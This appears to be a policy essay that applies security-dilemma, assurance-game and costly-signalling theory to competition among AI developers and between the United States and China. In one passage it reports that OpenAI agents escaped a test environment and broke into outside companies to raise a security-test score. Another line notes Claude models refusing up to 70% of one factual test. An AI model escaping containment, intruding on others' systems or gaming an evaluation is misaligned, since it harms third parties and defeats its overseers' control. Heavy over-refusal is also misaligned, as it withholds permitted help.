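| Disarming a nuclear rival | Only if it works almost perfectly | Probably not, since the rival can hide or add weapons | Hardly, because nobody can test it and one failure could cost a city |
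| Better targeting in a war over Taiwan | Possibly, in the opening days | Until the defender spreads out its forces or gets similar tools | Yes, but with a risk of nuclear escalation |
| A secret weakness in common encryption | Large for spying, less so for conquest | Until users switch, which may take years | Yes, if the attacker is discreet |
| Much faster economic growth | Potentially very large | Unclear | For influence and trade, but not for invading a nuclear power |

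The weakness in encryption comes closest to passing all three tests. The defender's best response is to replace the weak systems sooner, which Washington and Beijing can each do without trusting the other.

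## Checking for the same mechanisms between AI companies

A frontier developer that fears a rival has no military options, but it can hire away the rival's researchers, sue it, cut off its access to a useful model, or finish its own next model sooner. Finishing sooner matters most for safety, because a company in a hurry may test less. If companies cut corners because they fear each other, much of the harm may fall on people outside those companies.

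Companies also know more about each other than governments know about each other. Researchers change employers often, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Companies can also test a rival's public model on the day it comes out, but outsiders can't test the models a company keeps for internal use, which help build their successors. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

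Companies are subject to courts and regulators. In May OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. A government can order every developer in its territory to stop at once, which nobody could do to the powers of July 1914. In September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff that the company might slow down and seek coordination with other laboratories. However, Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* points out that antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, could hinder an industry-wide agreement.

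### What OpenAI's founders feared

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. The lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AGI to create a dictatorship. They added that they did not want OpenAI's structure to let Musk become a dictator either.

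Fear expressed in private is better evidence than fear expressed to voters or investors. These emails are still imperfect evidence, because the two sides in a lawsuit chose which ones to use, and because the founders needed Musk's money and so had reason to echo his worries.

It is hard to say whether the fear was a misperception. Hassabis and his co-founders had worried about the dangers of AI for years, and reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling to Google, so Musk may have misjudged them. But Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk because they worried about what anyone in sole control of AGI could do, whatever that person's intentions. That worry is closer to Fearon's commitment problem than to a misperception, and learning more about a rival's character would not have resolved it.

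They responded to the danger from one company by starting another. Anthropic's founders later did the same after leaving OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about. This is a kind of security dilemma, and it has probably sped up AI development more than any single misunderstanding.

Public quarrels between the companies are weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked the introduction of adverts in chatbots. Altman called the advertisements dishonest and accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI. He may have believed this, but the two companies were also competing for the same customers.

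### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

The companies' safety policies are more useful, because they set out what each company might do if a rival were careless.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies the safeguards that dangerous abilities require. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the wording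 may change. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 text.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Firstpost reports that it dropped the promise in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

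It also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up a restraint because of what it expected its rivals to do, before any of them had done it. This is the clearest sign among the companies of pressure to move first. A defender could say that Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure anyway, so withdrawing it early was more honest.

The new policy replaces the promise with commitments that depend on competitors. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or bring about a dramatic acceleration in AI progress:

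- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and will delay until it can.
- If one rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

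None of these covers the case where a careless rival is close behind. In that case Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it could also go ahead, partly by arguing that others were creating the danger anyway. If that argument played a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, would both have to approve the decision.

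The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry. These would protect society only if all the relevant companies used them, so whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's list of conditions.

### How one false report could weaken three companies' safeguards

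Suppose companies A, B and C each have safeguards worth 80 points out of 100, and all three follow the same rule. If a rival's safeguards are weaker, a company may lower its own halfway to the rival's level, so it always stays more protective than that rival.

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A news report wrongly claims that C has released a dangerous model with safeguards of 40, and A believes it | 60 | 80 | 80 |
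| B doubts the report but can see that A has relaxed its safeguards | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| C knows that the report is false but can also see what A has done | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| B and C respond to A a second time | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| The newspaper corrects its report | 60 | 65 | 65 |

Only A made a mistake. B and C responded to something that had really happened, so the correction changes nothing for them. It may not change much for A either, because the rule lets a company loosen its safeguards but never requires it to tighten them again. A can also point out that C's safeguards are now weaker and conclude that the report was roughly right, which would complete a misperception spiral.

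OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts would probably stop this at the first step. Its other conditions help less once one company has acted. A public admission keeps that company honest, but it also gives every rival the confirmation it needs to follow. The test of overall risk does little to prevent a series of small steps, because each company can say its own step adds little to the danger others have already created.

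Real safeguards can't be measured on a single scale, and no company follows a rule this mechanical, but the example suggests two fixes. A company could ask its rival about the report before acting on it, and it could make any relaxation of its safeguards expire after a month unless it had fresh evidence. In the example, A would then have to return to 80 after the correction, and B and C would no longer have an excuse for relaxing their own safeguards.

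More companies also mean more chances of a false alarm. If three companies watch each other, there are six pairs of watcher and watched. If the watcher in each pair has an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other company has dropped its safeguards, the chance of at least one such error in a year is 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). With ten companies there are 90 pairs, and at least one error is almost certain. In practice the errors would be correlated, since the companies read the same news. That would lower the chance of at least one error, but a shared error would mislead several companies at once.

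### Whether the companies would rather slow down together

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing, even if it knows its rivals will slow down. But the companies may be in an *assurance game*, in which each would rather slow down if it were confident that the others would too.

Suppose a company values a slowdown that everyone joins at 3, and racing while all its rivals slow down at 2. If at least one rival races, racing is worth 1 and slowing down is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that every rival will join, the company should slow down when:

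3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.5

With two rivals who decide independently, a company would have to be about 71% sure that each will hold back, and with nine, about 93% sure. If racing alone were worth 4, no assurance would be enough, and the company would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Much of what the companies have said and done fits an assurance game. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI down if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. In its company policy, Anthropic also promises to match its rivals if they all have strong safeguards, which is a strategy for an assurance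 game.

But signing is easy, and Anthropic itself has described a temptation to cheat. In June it argued that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Otherwise, it wrote, "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (quoted in Quartz, 2026), because any laboratory that carried on could take the lead. A company that is ahead might prefer a joint slowdown, then change its mind and race if it falls behind.

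The longer a lead lasts, the stronger the temptation. It would be very strong under commercial offence dominance, in which the first company to arrive takes the market for good. But so far leads have been short, and customers can switch models fairly easily. Automated research could make leads last longer. OpenAI and Anthropic both take that possibility seriously, but they have also accepted delays of weeks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it thought those weeks would decide everything.

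### How rivals have responded to restraint

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour, with some external safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company published results that partly favoured its rival. That summer Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The companies could therefore cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute. However, the tests covered only released models, and a company reveals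 little by letting a rival test a product it already sells.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a better test of how rivals treat restraint. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a security test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company cited security and alignment concerns. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards it has adopted since.

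No rival appears to have announced a matching pause at the time, or to have used OpenAI's pauses as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, as a company might if it thought a few days' lead was decisive. The pauses were too short to test this well. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between them, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

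Anthropic slowed down later. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment. It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and two months had passed since OpenAI's last pause, so there is little basis for calling the delay a response to OpenAI. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors did not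 expect the delay to do lasting damage.

Outside inspection offers better evidence of imitation. In the autumn, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar scheme with four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Amodei calls this kind of competition a "Race to the Top". But the White House had also called for such steps across the industry, so OpenAI may have been responding more to the government than to Anthropic.

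The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, could make false alarms less likely. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. If company A could get a quick and honest answer from company C, the sequence in the table would end at the first step. But according to The Next Web, the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and it provides for outside testing only "where appropriate". Google and Meta, two of the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic watch most closely, did not sign.

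The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not amount to a spiral. Competition has weakened at least one important promise, but no company is known to have relaxed a safeguard because it misread a rival. OpenAI's own rules require it to announce such a change, and it has apparently never announced one.

### The China threat as a business argument

All this assumes that the companies mean what they say about the race. Werner (2024) doubts this in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, arguing that laboratories and their investors began to describe AI as a contest with China because doing so attracted government support, encouraged the regulation they wanted and helped them avoid regulation they didn't want. She cites an article in which Altman warned about Chinese leadership in AI and called for large infrastructure investments that would benefit OpenAI. If she is right, the companies have reason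 to promote the race story whether or not they believe it.

Some companies' arguments about competition with China match their commercial interests. In March 2025, while defending itself against copyright lawsuits, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not. Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from the same Chinese threat. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, says that export controls help Huawei, while Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors need those chips, supports the controls.

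A convenient argument can still be sincere, and Werner accepts that Altman's and Amodei's early writings show a real belief that the winner of the AI race would take everything. The claim that companies use China to resist regulation also fits 2026 less well than 2024. Altman told reporters in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Amodei's November essay asks for laws that would require audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself, although he still rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both companies now cite China more to argue for limited regulation than to oppose regulation altogether. Sceptics can reply that established companies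 often welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

The distinction affects what governments should do. If executives sincerely misjudge China, better information might change their minds. If they repeat the story because it benefits their companies, the government has to change their incentives instead, for example with rules that bind every developer equally. Officials who hear the story may come to believe it sincerely even if the executives don't, much as German civilians accepted a war plan from an army that benefited from it. They therefore need assessments of Chinese AI from people with no commercial interest in the conclusions.

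One way to judge a company's sincerity is to see whether it makes sacrifices that are worthwhile only if the threat is real. Anthropic gives up very little by supporting chip controls. Protecting its model weights from Chinese spies is expensive and attracts few customers. Amodei gave better security for the weights as one of his two reasons for the November delay.

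## Sending a signal of restraint that a rival will believe

Reassurance works only between rivals that would both choose restraint if they trusted each other. If one prefers to race regardless of what the other does, it will treat the other's restraint as a chance to get ahead.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence could bring war, an AI that nobody controls, or the end of democracy in the country that won. They conclude that the United States and China would each prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and that each would build it only out of fear that the other was doing so. They call this a *trust dilemma*, and it has the same structure as the assurance game between companies.

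### Whether the AI race is a problem of trust

Suppose joint restraint is worth 10 to each government, racing alone is worth 2, racing against a rival that also races is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, a government should hold back too when:

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9

So it needs to be only about 11% confident in its rival's restraint. But if racing alone is worth 12, racing is better at every value of *p*, and no signal will help. The argument therefore depends on how much leaders expect to gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman think this gain is small because they doubt that the winner could control the result. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it is much larger.

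Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government races despite the danger. American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. To change their minds, a Chinese signal would have to lower their 20% estimate to below 10%. A signal that lowered it to 15% might improve relations, but the Americans would still race.

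The two governments' statements only partly fit a trust dilemma, since American officials keep insisting on staying ahead. Both countries also want ordinary AI for their economies and armed forces, and Katzke and Futerman themselves do not expect arms control to work for AI in general. Distrust is more likely to be the obstacle on narrower questions where neither side gains by acting alone, such as whether a machine may launch nuclear weapons.

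A government also needs a reason to reassure its rival. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that it has one only if the rival could otherwise protect itself in ways that hurt the government. American chip controls give China such a reason. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that the United States has one because an adversary might attack to stop an American AI programme it thought threatened its survival.

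Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But China is probably not certain. Suppose its officials see a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy their government. The combined risk is 6%. Persuading them that the chance of such use is only 20% would halve the combined risk, which might be enough to make an attack look foolish.

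### What makes a signal believable

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can *tie their hands* by arranging to be punished later if they break their word, usually by voters who heard the promise. Or they can *sink costs* by incurring them at once, for example by mobilizing troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) adds *installment costs*, which a state keeps incurring whatever it does later, and *reducible costs*, which it incurs at first but can partly recover by acting as it said it would.

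A sacrifice is informative only if a hostile state would lose more by making it than a peaceful state would. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a rival, whether it wants only security or has hostile plans.

| Cost to a security-seeking rival | Cost to a hostile rival | Who takes the step | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | Only the security-seeker, which gains 6 | The rival wants security |
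| 4 | 6 | Both, gaining 6 and 4 | Nothing |
| 12 | 14 | Neither | Nothing |

An analyst who initially saw a 30% chance that the rival was hostile should lower it to zero after seeing the step in the first row, but keep it at 30% after seeing the step in the second. In the third row, an impatient observer may take the absence of a grand gesture as proof of bad intentions, when even a peaceful state would have had to give up too much to make one.

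Patell and Guest point out that being trusted may be worth more to the hostile state than to the peaceful one. A government that plans to dominate its rivals gains enormously if they leave it alone until it is ready. If trust is worth 30 to such a government, it will accept a loss of 14 to be trusted. An informative step would then have to impose a loss of more than 30 on a hostile state and less than 10 on a peaceful one, and few steps do. Patell and Guest therefore consider sunk costs a poor way to show restraint in AI. Penalties for breaking a promise are better in principle, but a country with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation or the money.

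They add that the leaders who make a promise may want different things once they can have them.

### How large the first step should be

The sender can avoid some of these difficulties by starting with a small step, as Kydd proposed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). The version of Kydd's game that Yoder and Haynes tested on students gives a way to calculate how large that step should be.

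A peaceful state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it cheats a partner that cooperates, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if it cooperates and its partner cheats. A hostile state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 for cheating a partner that cooperates and 1 if both sides cooperate. Let *t* be the chance that the other side is peaceful, and let *s* be the stakes of the first step as a share of those of the main decision that follows.

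- A hostile state that pretends to be peaceful gives up *s* in the first round and expects to gain 2*t* by cheating in the second. It will not bother to pretend if *s* is greater than 2*t*.
- A peaceful state that cooperates expects to lose *s*(1 − 2*t*) in the first round, compared with cheating, and to gain 2*t* in the second. It will take the risk if *s* is less than 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*).

If each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful, the stakes of the first step should be between two-thirds and twice those of the main decision. If the chance is only one in ten, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25% of the main decision's stakes. Kydd is right that a suitable step always exists, but the range is very narrow for distrustful governments, and they are unlikely to know exactly how much they distrust each other. This may partly explain why so many peaceful pairs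 in the experiment ended in conflict when trust was low.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a less mathematical version of the idea in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side in an arms race would take a series of conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it. The steps would vary in kind and grow riskier only as the other side responded. Osgood called this Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

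President Kennedy, who knew the book, tried something like it in June 1963. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did. The United States and the Soviet Union then made other mutual gestures, which they neither negotiated in detail nor verified, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project on Russia. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this "a policy of reciprocal example". By August the two countries had signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests.

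An earlier attempt to halt nuclear testing had gone worse. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the moratorium became firm only after seven months and many hurried tests. It then lasted almost three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Domestic pressure to resume testing and doubts about verification had troubled the talks.

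Osgood's method can't fully explain the 1963 test ban treaty. The Cuban crisis had already frightened both governments, and the treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. In a statistical study of how the Cold War ended, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff found that hostile behaviour overrode the effect of Soviet unilateral gestures. They gave more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power.

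Osgood's first steps are also easy for a hostile state to copy, because they require little sacrifice and can be readily reversed. Their main use is to find out whether the other side will reciprocate, so that both can move on to steps that require greater sacrifice.

### Two British offers to Germany

In 1912 Britain and Germany tried to slow their competition in battleships. In February the British cabinet sent Richard Haldane, the war secretary, who had studied in Germany and admired the country, to Berlin. The cabinet wanted Germany to drop or reduce a new naval bill. In return, Britain would promise not to attack Germany without provocation and would discuss colonies in Africa. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany found itself in a war it had not started. Admiral Tirpitz refused to give up the bill and offered only to build its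 three extra battleships over more years.

Sir Edward Grey and his officials suspected that Germany wanted Britain neutral so that it could deal with France and Russia. German leaders suspected that Britain wanted cheap safety at sea while keeping its friendships with Germany's enemies. Haldane brought home a copy of the bill, and its extra crews and larger number of ships kept ready for war alarmed the Admiralty more than the three battleships did. Grey would not promise neutrality, and the German parliament passed the bill that spring.

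Germany's concession, delaying three battleships, was a weak signal of restraint because an aggressive Germany could have made it almost as easily as a peaceful one. The neutrality pledge was too risky even for a Britain with no hostile plans toward Germany, because Britain might have had to stand by while France lost a war.

Yoder's distinction between reassurance and bargaining also helps explain the failure. A state that wants to reassure a rival plays down their differences, while one that wants concessions exaggerates them. Tirpitz hoped the fleet would force Britain to offer better terms, so he had good reason to seem unwilling to compromise while Bethmann Hollweg needed Germany to seem harmless.

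Each government also undercut the mission in public. The Kaiser announced the coming naval bill the day before Haldane arrived. Two days later, while Haldane was still in Berlin, Winston Churchill, who then ran the navy, called the German fleet "more in the nature of a luxury". The phrase deeply offended people in Germany.

Churchill made the second offer in Parliament on 18 March 1912. He suggested that both countries take a "naval holiday" in 1913. If Germany did not build its three large ships that year, Britain would not build the five it had planned in reply. The Kaiser sent word that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Churchill tried again in 1913, and the Germans again declined.

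The offer of a year without building warships would have preserved Britain's lead. Even a Britain determined to keep Germany weak for ever would have been glad to make it, so the Germans learned little from it about British intentions. They also worried that a pause would leave their shipyards idle. Relations did improve in 1913, mainly because Germany was spending more on its army and the two governments worked together over the Balkans.

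An American proposal that both countries stop training larger models would be a weak signal of restraint because it would preserve the American lead. The Baruch Plan had the same weakness. To convince its rival, Washington would have to give up something that a government bent on dominance would insist on keeping, such as part of its lead in AI.

### Options for AI, from cheap to expensive

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, applies the four kinds of cost to AI. The table lists the study's examples and some of Patell and Guest's, roughly in order of what they would cost a peaceful government.

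| Option | Kind of cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statements and votes in international bodies | Tied hands | A hostile government can make them too |
| Instructions that tell AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Mostly tied hands | The developer can change them, and models don't always obey |
| Test facilities for AI systems | Sunk | A hostile government also wants AI that works |
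| Licences for the most powerful models | Sunk | Weak rules slow nobody |
| A duty to consult Congress before a first strike | Tied hands | Presidents may find a way round it |
| Continuous accounting for chips in data centres | Installment | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| AI chips held in a country that could confiscate them | Reducible | Few governments would agree to it |

Strict licensing looks the most promising of these. A government that feared accidents would want it anyway, so a peaceful state would give up little by adopting it. A government racing to superintelligence would lose a great deal if the rules slowed its best developers. Licensing also doesn't leave a country open to attack if the rival fails to respond. Between 1985 and 1987, Gorbachev freed dissidents and made it easier for persecuted Soviet Jews to emigrate. These domestic steps led Western governments to trust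 him more without making the Soviet Union easier to invade. The licences would have to cover the government's own projects, though, or Beijing would assume that the race was continuing there in secret.

The rule about Congress shows how much the wording of a commitment matters. American presidents have often used force first and reported to Congress within 48 hours, and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not legally "hostilities". Patell and Guest note that one proposed reform covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week or that the president expects to last that long. An attack by AI might involve no soldiers and end within an hour. China could not easily make a similar promise, because its legislature does not act independently of the party leadership.

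The last option works like a deposit. The United States would keep many AI chips abroad, use them remotely for ordinary work, and lose them if it attacked. This avoids a problem with money, which a government could collect before breaking its promise. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a much stronger United States might take them back. Patell and Guest admit that such schemes are far outside what American officials would now consider.

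A signal of restraint can also cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules on autonomous weapons, foreign governments might conclude that it had built something new and frightening. Making such a change as part of a routine review would be safer.

### The pledges on human control

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge required them to give up very little. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, and even an aggressive government does not want a machine to start a nuclear war without its permission. Aggressive and restrained states would both have signed, so the pledge revealed almost nothing about either country's ambitions.

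The pledge still had some value. When two governments already want the same thing, they can use a joint statement to learn what the other expects, and officials can cite it when a general or a contractor proposes something reckless. But the pledge did not define control, so a president could make the final decision while relying on an AI system that has wrongly reported incoming missiles. The two governments also did not arrange any way to check on each other.

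The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 seems to go further than the nuclear pledge, because it also covers conventional forces. This could make it harder to keep, since armed forces that wait for human approval may lose time against ones that don't. Actually keeping the promise would therefore be stronger evidence of restraint than the nuclear pledge was.

But the public terms are vague. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are different promises. Using a system that shoots down missiles within seconds might break the first promise but not the second. An officer who approves a machine's list of 500 targets without reading it might satisfy both.

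China has not publicly confirmed even that much. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control but does not describe any specific safety mechanism. The most detailed version of the understanding comes from an American official's television interview. Until the two governments publish the same text, neither can easily accuse the other of breaking the understanding. It is useful as a statement of what both say they want, but it is weak evidence that either will accept a military disadvantage to get it.

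### How rivals come to disbelieve a signal

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. He may have meant it, but his term ends in January 2029, and Chinese planners have to think about American AI after that.

Good behaviour may not reassure a suspicious rival. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions. Yoder notes that American observers could not tell whether this showed good intentions, because a China with hostile plans would also have cooperated while it was weak. Chinese officials can reason in the same way about an American government that is restrained today but expects to be much stronger in five years. They may also judge that government by what American companies do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program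 for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. An executive who talks about permanent military superiority can therefore weaken a diplomat's efforts to reassure China.

Voters can also make promises of restraint harder to believe. A leader who backs down from a threat looks weak, so making a threat commits the leader quite strongly. Voters who distrust a rival are less likely to punish a leader for breaking a friendly promise to it. The evidence on this is divided. Yoder cites experiments in which leaders faced a smaller penalty for breaking an assurance than for breaking a threat, or no penalty, while Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that found such penalties can make assurances believable. Hostile voters do help in one way, because they make a concession politically risky to offer. A president who eased chip controls against the wishes of Congress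 would be taking such a risk, which would give Beijing more reason to believe the concession was sincere.

In November, though, Washington tightened the controls three days before the summit. In Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also describes a brief hug and some hand-holding. A Chinese analyst comparing the week's events would have given the most weight to the chip rule, because it will cost American suppliers some business, while the pledge and the hug involved almost no sacrifice.

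The pledge and the rule also concerned different issues. The pledge was about human control of weapons, a military question, but in public Beijing has complained mainly about American efforts to hold back its companies. Even a sincere promise about weapons does not address that complaint. Yoder sees this as a general problem with reassurance, since a rival often can't tell whether a friendly act reflects a government's wider aims or only its view of one issue.

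Washington may have had good reasons for the timing, because a long warning would have given Chinese companies time to rent more chips before the rule took effect. But Washington could have told Beijing privately a day or two ahead, explained which military uses worried it, and said what would lead it to relax the limits, all without weakening the rule. An agreed text on human control would also be easy to bring to the leaders' next meeting in Miami.

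## Setting up a hotline for AI incidents

A private explanation is useful only if someone receives it, believes it and can act on it. The rulers of 1914 could reach each other by telegram within hours, and they did so repeatedly in the last week of July.

### What the messages of July 1914 changed

On 26 July Sir Edward Grey proposed that the German, French and Italian ambassadors meet him in London to look for a settlement, as ambassadors had done during the Balkan Wars. Germany refused the next day, objecting that this would put Austria-Hungary on trial. The proposal had reached Berlin quickly and clearly, but German leaders did not want it.

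From 29 July the Kaiser and the Tsar, who were relatives, exchanged telegrams in English, signed "Willy" and "Nicky". One telegram from the Kaiser persuaded the Tsar to put off general mobilization for a night. Another, which the Tsar sent early on 30 July, backfired. He was trying to reassure the Kaiser that the Russian measures then in force were defensive, but he mentioned that he had decided on them five days earlier. The Kaiser concluded that Russia had gained nearly a week's head start while asking him to mediate, and he lost interest in mediating. The Tsar had also suggested sending the dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia to The Hague for arbitration. The Kaiser ignored this in his replies, and German officials left that telegram out of the collection they published when war began.

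On 1 August the German ambassador in London reported that Grey seemed to be offering to keep Britain and France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. This report led the Kaiser to ask Moltke to send the whole army east. He also ordered a division to halt at the Luxembourg border, although an advance party had already crossed it. At about eleven that night King George V replied that there must have been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let the attack go ahead. A telephone call to Grey could have cleared up the misunderstanding in minutes, but it would only have removed the pause in the German advance.

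How much a better line would have helped depends on why the war happened. If frightened governments misread each other, Russian officials could have used it to explain their early measures before German intelligence discovered them, when the explanation would have been easier to believe. If Germany wanted war, quicker contact would not have prevented it and might have helped Germany stall. If Vienna and Berlin were gambling that Russia or Britain would stay out, the most valuable message would have been a plain British warning several days before 29 July. Grey could have sent that warning by ordinary telegram, but the cabinet had not yet made a decision for him to report.

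### The record since 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It linked teleprinters rather than telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of a hasty translation. Operators encrypted the messages with random key tapes used only once, and sent test messages every hour to detect faults.

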